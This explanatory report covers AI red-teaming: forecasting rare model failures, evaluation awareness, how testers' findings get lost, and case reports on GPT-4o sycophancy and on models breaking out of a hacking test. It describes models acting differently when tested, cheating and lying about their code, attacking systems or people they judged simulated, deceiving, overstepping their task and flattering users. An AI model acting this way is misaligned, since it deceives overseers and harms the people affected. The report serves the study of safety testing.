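Prompts differ in how likely they are to produce a failure. An average rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails once in 1,000 runs, or that one prompt in 1,000 fails every time. In the second situation, the fixer will see the failure immediately with the original prompt and probably never with another. If *n* prompts have failure rates p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the formula becomes:

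chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The worst few prompts often contribute much of the risk, and a small test may not include them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how often the worst prompts will cause failures. They measure each test prompt's failure rate, even when it is far too low to show up in a single answer, and look at how the highest rates grow as they test more prompts.

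Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in 10,000 runs, or 10^−4, and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 1,000 runs, or 10^−3. Using ten times as many prompts cut the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent's size will be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail about once in 49 runs. The actual method gives each prompt a score of −log(−log p), where p is its probability of failing, then fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

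Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. That is a big improvement for safety, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

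They also tested whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because the test has not yet revealed the problem.

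The method is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the top ten, and it assumes that people will use the model much as the testers did. Jones and colleagues checked it only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. A multiple-choice answer also may not predict what an agent does in an open-ended task. The method can't discover a new failure, because someone has to define the failure before measuring its rate, but it could help once a red-teamer has seen one and can describe it precisely.

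Angell and colleagues estimated low failure rates for single prompts using 10 to 20 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. They altered the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, counted the failures, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model fails in ten runs out of 500, and each bad answer is 200 times more likely than it would be from the original model, the estimated original rate is 10 ÷ 500 ÷ 200, or one in 10,000. But working out the alteration requires a set of examples of the bad behaviour, and a novel failure may have only one.

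Old logs are another source of evidence. By the time Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had been looking for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious. Rerunning tests anywhere near that many times would be too expensive. Such a search can still miss a failure if nobody knows what signs to look for, or if the relevant logs aren't in the collection.

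### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examines this among other problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

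A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. But in Anthropic's own audit of the model, 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not say which way the behaviour changed or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make it cheat much less often. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the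 model was told about the test rather than left to suspect it. At the rates for Fable 5.2, five reruns without the line would have an 87% chance of showing cheating at least once, compared with 30% for five reruns with it.

If a retest looks like a test to the model, the upper bound on the failure rate applies only to its behavior in tests. More runs won't solve this, because even 2,995 clean results would only give a fixer a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, not in ordinary use.

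Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the UK AISI incident in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A rater should be reluctant to dismiss the original finding just because the model "knew it wasn't real".

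A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes it harder to tell whether a fix worked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test.

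Starting a retest from a real conversation can make it less conspicuous. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took people's conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off at a certain point, and had the new model write the next reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for types of bad behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. It cannot measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). A failure just below that limit could still happen almost 50 times in ten million messages.

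### Keeping a finding open

A report that nobody can reproduce may also be wrong. People misread logs and automated judges make mistakes. UK AISI, for example, had to revise its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false positives. A real failure may also depend on one bizarre prompt that no user would type. To check this, a fixer can run 20 rewordings 50 times each instead of running the original prompt 1,000 times, although the original still needs enough runs to show that the failure happens at all.

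However, raters can be too quick to dismiss a failure as a mistake. In the Fable 5.2 experiment, the experimenter skimmed some runs that a grader had marked as cheating, and the model's explanations made them look like false positives. A closer look showed that the model had lied about the numbers in its code. An error in the set-up doesn't necessarily excuse the model either, and it can expose behaviour worth knowing about, even if nobody would want to repeat the error. UK AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was accidentally impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

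A company therefore needs a rule for reports that it can neither confirm nor dismiss. It could mark them "unconfirmed" and keep the severity the failure would have if it were real. Beside the severity, the rater would write what the retest showed, such as "no failures in 20 runs, rate could be up to 14%, model mentioned a test in 12 of the runs". An executive would then not mistake the failure for a proven or disproven one.

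The rater could close the finding after identifying the mistake that led to it, for example by checking the log and seeing that the test suite had in fact run again and passed. The rater could also close it after enough clean runs under the original conditions, if the company had decided beforehand what failure rate it would tolerate. To support a rate of at most 100 failures in ten million uses, the rater would need about 300,000 clean runs, which is feasible for a short question but not for a task that takes an agent all day. For a task that long, someone with authority would have to accept the risk in writing or leave the finding open.

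An open finding only needs another look when the model changes or another team reports something similar. A second report from people who had not heard of the first could be stronger evidence than thousands of reruns, unless both teams relied on the same faulty judge. But if every odd answer stays open indefinitely, the list will get too long to read, so it makes sense to let minor ones expire after a few months and keep failures that would be serious if real open for longer.

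## What AI testers say happens to their findings

A company with good rules for open findings can still lose many findings, for example if testers feel pressure to stop looking. AI companies publish little about this, but several groups of researchers have interviewed testers. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or did closely related work. Some tested their own employer's products, some worked for outside firms hired to attack clients' systems, and five were university researchers.

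These interviews can show what sometimes goes wrong, but not how often. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience of red teaming. They described events from memory, and Ren and colleagues did not compare their accounts with those of the engineers who received the findings. Most participants looked for harmful content, such as racial bias, pornography or banned terms, rather than for agents that misreport their work. A banned word is visible in a model's output, but somebody has to compare a false report with the log to notice that it is false. The interviews are therefore better evidence about pressure on testers than about details lost between teams.

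### Pressure to let the defenders win

Eleven participants said testing began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean a redesign and a delay. Companies often set the red team against a "blue team", which defends the system, and managers may prefer the blue team to win. One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should lose to avoid "a lot of potential trouble later on".

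Another outsourced tester had worked on weather prediction software. His team first made up entertaining reports of weather disasters, and leaders thought the results might be useful for promotion on social media. Then the testers got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The leaders were furious and told them to stop. According to the tester, the blue team had no way to fix the flaw, which was in the system's architecture.

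Little information was lost in the weather case, since the leaders knew enough about the flaw to be angry. The tester didn't say whether they then decided to accept the flaw, which would have meant overruling the finding. The first case is worse in one respect, because a tester who eases off leaves no finding to overrule. The company's records would show a successful defence, and an executive reading them could not tell that the testers had held back.

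Both stories come from outsourced testers, whose employers depend on keeping clients happy. An in-house tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up described a milder conflict, with a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The defenders might also tell these stories differently. For example, the weather team had disabled some monitoring features for its attacks, and an engineer could fairly ask whether a real attacker could have done the same.

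A company that tests an AI model only at the end of development gets its clearest findings when they are hardest to act on, but there are good reasons to test late. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews from 2023 and 2024 and on visits to three public testing events. Most of the practitioners interviewed thought red teaming was most effective shortly before release, after other checks. One pointed out that a product's use and context are clear by then. Another said that a full exercise for every small change to a model would be expensive and slow down experiments.

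### Lists of what to look for

Some testers could report only certain kinds of failure. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to write prompts that might get the chatbot to repeat them. At a social media company, four testers divided up a list of keywords to test a system that wrote comments under users' posts. One of them told Ren and colleagues that the team never discussed anything beyond the assigned words.

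A list like this works reasonably well for checking compliance with a rule about words, but it is useless for most alignment failures. In the invented coding agent case, the false message "all tests passed" contains no word that anyone would ban. A tester who noticed the problem anyway would have nowhere to record it and would probably get little credit for raising it.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said regulators were unlikely to single it out, so it would not be the least compliant firm in AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". Such a company has little reason to look for failures that regulators haven't named. A product manager working on AI for schools had his team test more broadly, including for misleading content that it called "not good" rather than "harmful". The looser label covers more findings, but a rater may assume they are all minor.

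The government chatbot's testers also had to avoid attacks that were already public, because their manager assumed that engineers would have fixed those. This saves time if the assumption is right, but nobody checks the repairs. When a failure is rare, a repair can appear to work even if it has changed nothing.

### Junior finders and senior fixers

In one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. In another project, the whole red team was four part-time interns. An intern can write an excellent report and still find it hard to contradict a senior engineer who calls the problem unimportant. Interns are also unlikely to know whom to approach if the engineer ignores them.

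Ren and colleagues call red teams "consistently small", but they don't give the size of most of the opposing blue teams, and the red teams their participants described ranged from four to 50 people. A small team can also gain influence. The tester whose boss wanted the red team to lose said his team started using ChatGPT to produce many versions of each piece of false information, and eventually began leading the exercises.

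When testers leave, they take their knowledge with them, and a fixer who later has a question about one of their reports may have nobody to ask. Participants described distress from looking at violent or sexual material, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman's predecessor, who had resigned, told her that checking AI-generated pornography had affected his private life.

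### When a finding becomes a row in a dataset

A company may turn a finding into a permanent test to check every new model for the same failure. The finding then becomes a row in a dataset, typically with a prompt, an answer and a label. Anyone who reduces a conversation to a row has to decide what to leave out. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study offers little evidence about how companies handle their own reports.

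The messages leading up to a failure are often lost first. Nineteen of the 22 testers worked with single exchanges, in which a user writes one message and the model replies. One of the other three explained that a model may refuse a direct question about building a bomb but give detailed instructions after a longer conversation that hides the purpose. If the dataset keeps only the final message, a new model may pass the test and still have the problem.

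A single label also has to cover many different cases. Some models refuse a request in their first sentence and then answer it anyway. Others comply but give bomb instructions that are fictional and would not work. One participant said an automated judge could give different scores to the same prompt. Another couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

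The people who choose prompts for a dataset also make judgements about severity that later users may not notice. One participant mostly selected requests for illegal advice because he thought they were more serious than fake news about celebrities. Ten of the 22 participants reused other people's datasets and often inherited their categories. Some checked what they had inherited, and one removed 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with the labels.

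Novel failures are especially easy to lose. One participant set up 22 categories before testing began, which made the results systematic but left no obvious place for a failure that fit none of them. Another read what users had done to a chatbot and then sorted it into six groups. The second method can reveal a new kind of failure, but it depends more on the researcher's judgement.

For the coding agent, the row might contain the request to fix a bug, the message "all tests passed" and the label "false". It would omit the crash, the honest attempts and the red-teamer's doubts. Datasets are still useful because people can't read every chat. One participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million. A company can use the short row for testing and attach the full log and the finder's notes for anyone who has to interpret a failure.

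### After the testers report

Singh and colleagues found that companies rarely told outside testers what they had done about a finding. Will Pearce, a security practitioner, told the researchers that AI red teaming could be a waste of time because developers "haven't created those feedback loops". An academic who had taken part in one exercise said the developers might use his team's prompts to update their safety filters, but he never learned whether they had.

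Developers may act on a finding without telling the tester, but then the tester cannot point out that a repair is too narrow. Some contracted testers also kept findings from the company that had hired them. They worried that if they reported a safety problem and later spoke about it publicly, they would break their confidentiality agreements, which were meant to let the company share unfinished work safely.

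One practitioner whose company had drawn him into red teaming said that when someone finds a strange new failure, colleagues push back because "you cannot make a policy on one example". They look for more examples and ask whether the pattern resembles a known harm. If it doesn't, the company has to create a new label for it, which he called "an excruciatingly long and drawn-out process". Measuring one problem first also delays measuring and fixing others.

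This is one person's description, and a delayed finding is not necessarily dropped. Looking for more examples before changing a policy is also sensible. But a known kind of failure skips the labelling step, so a novel one will usually take longer to reach someone who can fix it, even if both are equally serious and everyone does their job well.

Singh and colleagues also interviewed a safety practitioner who trained models, a role close to the fixer's. She could change a model's training data and objective but had no control over how customers adapted or used it. In her view, the people who know how to reduce harm are far "upstream", while those with the power to do it are "downstream". So even if a finding about a customer's product reached her team and she understood it completely, there might be no one in a position to fix it.

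Some repairs also have to wait for the next model. An auditor told Singh and colleagues that red-team findings might lead to further training of an existing model but would not justify retraining a large one from scratch. A finding that waits a year can be lost when staff change. Ren and colleagues cite research by Ali and colleagues on ethics work in technology companies, which found that reorganisations disrupted institutional memory and important relationships.

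Individuals often carry findings across these gaps. Ren and colleagues also cite Deng and colleagues (2023), who found that industry practitioners often did "bridging work" between roles because people had trouble understanding and evaluating one another's concerns about fairness. Practitioners could also fit fairness into an existing requirement, such as a privacy assessment, so that a finding became part of a process people already followed. This works less well for a novel failure, because whoever translates it into a familiar category may leave out the part that was new. If bridging is nobody's official job, it may also stop when the person doing it leaves.

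### How Microsoft divides the work

Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team describe a more explicit division of work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations. The red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to develop fixes.

The red team describes each failure by the system, the person using it, the steps that produced the failure, the weakness behind it and the impact. The person can be an ordinary user who meant no harm, so the format is broader than Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws, which mostly assumes an attacker. The format still suits some alignment failures badly. For example, nobody had done anything to make the agent deceive its grader.

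Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why harmful outputs are harder to deal with than ordinary security flaws. When a prompt produces a bad answer, the testers may not know why it happened or how often it will happen again, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Security flaws, they write, are "usually reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity". The claim about severity is too strong, given how much the professionals surveyed by Wunder and colleagues disagreed about ordinary flaws.

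Two of their five case studies illustrate the difference. In one, an outdated component in a video-processing system could let an attacker reach internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In the other, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people by hand. Fifty pictures are enough to reveal a strong bias, but the bias doesn't come from an outdated component that developers can replace.

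Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a repair in only one of the five cases, the video system. They may have left out other repairs because they were writing about testing, and they don't say how many findings the product teams fixed. They were also writing about their own employer, so they had less freedom than an anonymous interviewee to describe findings that led to no fix.

Two of the team's practices should help with novel failures. The team can define new categories of harm and build tests for them, so testers do not have to fit a strange finding under an old label. Microsoft also put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of testing and repair. Repeated rounds give testers a chance to see whether a fix dealt with the problem they had in mind.

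### What testers and owners owe each other

Red teaming has a longer history in computer security than in AI, and some practitioners think AI companies have borrowed the name without the obligations. Singh and colleagues describe obligations on both sides. Security testers are supposed to improve their client's security as well as break in, and coordinated disclosure gives the owner time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it. The owner usually has mature processes for assessing and repairing flaws before it invites a red team. Pearce said that much of what AI companies call red teaming is a search for ordinary problems that they should have dealt with earlier.

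If he is right, AI red teams are doing two jobs, and the routine one may crowd out the search for surprises. The company that receives their findings may also have no procedure for handling them.

But computer security is not as orderly as this comparison suggests, and letting the blue team win is evidently a problem there too. Singh and colleagues cite cases in which organisations took machines offline before a test to avoid embarrassing results. Ren and colleagues cite research in which red teams' grading of defenders led to blame, distrust and low morale.

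The obligations are also harder to meet for a model. A governance expert told Singh and colleagues that the comparison with cybersecurity "completely falls flat" at the repair stage, because no definitive patch exists. Another practitioner said the solution is often to change the software around the model. A model's owner therefore can't always promise testers a fix. It can still tell them what it decided and why, so they can at least object if it misunderstood the finding.

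### The case for separate teams

A company might reduce these losses by having the same people find and fix failures. Some of Ren and colleagues' participants already worked this way. One planned attacks, analysed the results and suggested improvements to other departments. Another's team attacked its own app and identified where and how to fix it. Someone who does both jobs doesn't have to explain the finding to anyone else, and can check a fix against the original concern.

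The drawback of working closely with developers is that testers may start to think like them. One participant said that testers who know how developers trained a model look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative. He was a university researcher, so he may not have been describing his own experience of working beside a blue team. But Singh and colleagues heard similarly that testers need to know a system well enough to see where it might fail, while too much familiarity leads to complacency and a focus on known failures. Neither study compared the findings of testers who worked closely with developers with the findings of those who didn't.

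People who have to fix everything they report have a reason to report less, especially near a deadline. A separate team has less to lose from reporting an awkward finding, as long as the head of the product doesn't control the team's budget and promotions.

Keeping testers and fixers separate can also protect the tests. Ren and colleagues argue that when defenders see a list of planned risks in advance, they strengthen the system against those risks, which makes the tests less useful. This is a serious problem for language models, since developers can train a model to pass a known test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Fixers need the details of a failure to repair it, but testers can withhold some of the variations they will use to check the repair.

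These arguments are mostly about how testers choose what to try. They aren't reasons for a tester to stop being involved after filing a report. A company could let testers plan their attacks without the developers and then have them work with the fixer until the retest. The testers would probably pick up some of the fixer's assumptions over time, so the company would also need to bring in new testers who had not worked with that team.

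## Case report: the GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot excessively agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI also explained why it had released the model despite its own testers' reservations, which AI companies rarely explain.

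OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

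OpenAI traced the problem to training, in which it rates a model's responses with several reward signals and makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

### What each check could detect

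OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the launch.

| Check | What it measured | Could it reveal sycophancy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and usefulness, using stored datasets | Only with a test for it, and there was none | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Probably not in ordinary conversations | Good enough to proceed |
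| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Yes, if they recognised it | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Clicks, preferences between answers, and usage | Not reliably, since people may like flattery | Favourable |

Even a bad sycophancy score might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI already tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block releases.

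The user trial was the most misleading check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them to make their answers "look preferable". A trial based on people's preferences will tend to count this as a success. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up clicks in training, so a trial that counted such clicks was a poor independent check on the training's effects.

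### What the testers said, and what nobody said

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. None of this work had become part of the release tests. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

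If this account is right, the decision-makers overruled a vague warning. OpenAI describes them as choosing between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". But nobody told them specifically that the model was too eager to please. Researchers knew about sycophancy, but the release process didn't connect that concept to what the testers had observed.

A more specific warning would have changed what the trial results meant. A manager who hears that a model feels off has some reason to relax when users turn out to like it. That reason disappears if the manager hears that the model flatters people, because people often enjoy flattery.

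Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. The version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had won the user trial, and people who tried it were more likely to come back daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

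If the decision-makers read that Slack channel, they overruled a much clearer finding than OpenAI's account suggests. But only the testers may have read it, in which case their diagnosis never reached the decision-makers. OpenAI's wording fits either case, since a problem can come up in a Slack channel without anyone flagging it in the formal tests. Employees had a reason to remember their warnings as clear, and OpenAI had a reason to remember them as vague. Still, three people are unlikely to have invented a Slack channel, so some testers had probably named the problem.

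Low status doesn't explain much here, because OpenAI's testers were experienced model designers, unlike the interns who made up one of the red teams that Ren and colleagues describe.

Other evidence was scattered around the company. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also studied how ChatGPT affected its users, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That correlation doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the harm, but it was a reason to distrust a trial that counted more frequent use as a good result. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI started to connect this evidence only after the April update failed.

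The word "tone" may also have made the problem sound minor. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of the cases, and the conversations did not necessarily cause the crises. But the cases suggest that excessive agreement can be far more serious than an annoying writing style.

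### Would different instructions have helped?

OpenAI does not say what it had asked its testers to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) examined how much such instructions matter, starting with a review of 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions amounted to "make the AI behave badly", while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each.

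The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, including ones from Anthropic and Meta, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific also named instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

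| Instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Broad / intermediate / specific, all harms | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Broad / intermediate / specific, psychological harm only | 20.7% / 16.0% / 22.7% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of the harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |

Changing the kind of harm named typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers repeated the work with a more capable attacker.

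The results for examples and definitions are weaker than they look. Each of the five original sets either had examples or didn't, and likewise for definitions, so some other difference between the sets could be responsible. The researchers suggest that definitions may have triggered the models' safety refusals, which would not be a problem for a human tester.

The study's most relevant conclusion for OpenAI is that a test cannot establish the absence of harms its instructions never covered. But the study doesn't show that asking testers to look for sycophancy would have prevented the launch. It used AI attackers, did not test sycophancy, and measured how often attacks on a named harm worked rather than whether testers noticed an unnamed one. For psychological harm, the category closest to sycophancy, attacks succeeded only two percentage points more often with the most specific instructions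 than with the broadest. OpenAI's testers had already noticed something without being told to look for it, so better instructions might have helped most by giving them a name for it and a place to report it.

### How much is a bad feeling worth?

In OpenAI's defence, testers may often feel uneasy about models that turn out to be harmless, and we remember their doubts about HH because it failed. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) writes that weird models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. Many programmers, for example, thought Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because of its odd behaviour, but the problems were minor. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, most of them favourable, and finds it understandable that researchers trusted what they could measure.

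This is a good reason not to treat every doubt as a veto. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about earlier updates, so outsiders cannot calculate how often they were right. The testers may also have missed a problem in the previous version, GG, which Altman later described as too sycophantic. Neither account mentions them objecting before GG's release.

As an invented example, suppose that ten out of 100 updates are badly sycophantic, and that testers are uneasy about eight of those and about 27 of the 90 harmless ones. Only eight of the 35 warnings, or 23%, would be right. Investigating each warning would still be justified if missing a bad update were more than about 4.4 times as bad as having to investigate.

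The decision-makers treated the successful user trial as evidence against the testers' warning, which made sense only if sycophantic updates were less likely than harmless ones to do well in trials. If instead 80% of sycophantic updates and 60% of harmless ones did well, a good result would raise the chance that the update was sycophantic from 23% to 28%.

OpenAI could also have delayed the launch of HH for a few days and asked the uneasy testers to collect examples. A company could learn how much weight such warnings deserve by asking testers to record their doubts before every launch and later comparing those doubts with what happened.

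### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. The fuller account of 2 May called the launch "the wrong call" and announced several changes:

- The safety review would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds to block a launch.
- OpenAI would block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even if user trials looked good.
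- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process.
- Some users might be able to volunteer for an earlier round of testing.
- Release notes would explain even subtle updates and their known limitations.

OpenAI's immediate repair was incomplete. It replaced HH with GG, even though Altman acknowledged publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's leadership therefore knew about the problem with GG, and keeping GG looks more like a decision to accept the risk than a lost finding.

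GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. This is evidence that OpenAI worked on the problem, but it doesn't show that the company gave testers' doubts more weight. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A tester's vague objection could still conflict with a measure that the company badly wanted to improve.

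Better evidence came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as grounds for blocking a launch, and this time it did. That promise may not fully explain the decision, because OpenAI was also developing newer safety guidelines, including ones for investigating misalignment incidents.

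Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done. The decision on Astra therefore did not test the harder promise, to act on a qualitative warning when the numbers look good. OpenAI may have delayed other models because testers felt uneasy, since a quiet delay would leave no public trace, but neither GPT-5 nor Astra is an example of this.

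### Complaints without a cause at Anthropic

ChatGPT's users exposed the sycophancy problem within days because the update reached everyone and the flattery was easy to see. A few months later, Anthropic's users had a harder time getting a problem with Claude diagnosed. Three infrastructure faults were making Claude's answers worse. Although these were not alignment failures, they show how a company can receive many accurate complaints and still not know what is wrong.

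*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Around 25 August, engineers introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could exclude the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error much more common. At its worst, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

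The faults affected people unevenly. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. On Google's cloud service, the same error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Two customers could therefore disagree in good faith about whether Claude had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic received "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

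Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff had no clear way to match them to recent changes and did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic's users were describing symptoms of changes they didn't know about, whereas OpenAI's uneasy testers were discussing a particular model that was awaiting a decision.

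The history of one of the faults also resembles an overly narrow repair. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most probable word. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. Anthropic could not reproduce this fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution, which was a sensible response to an unconfirmed report and much easier than retraining a model.

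Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of the systems that customers use. But in March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code and related products again made Claude seem worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic explains that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. One bug made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated display change hid this bug in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Anthropic said that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made the repairs possible, and that more of its employees would start using the public version of Claude Code.

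## Case report: the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when the models broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour several times in the weeks before. The sequence of events comes mainly from a technical report that OpenAI published in August, with many events timed to the minute, and from its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

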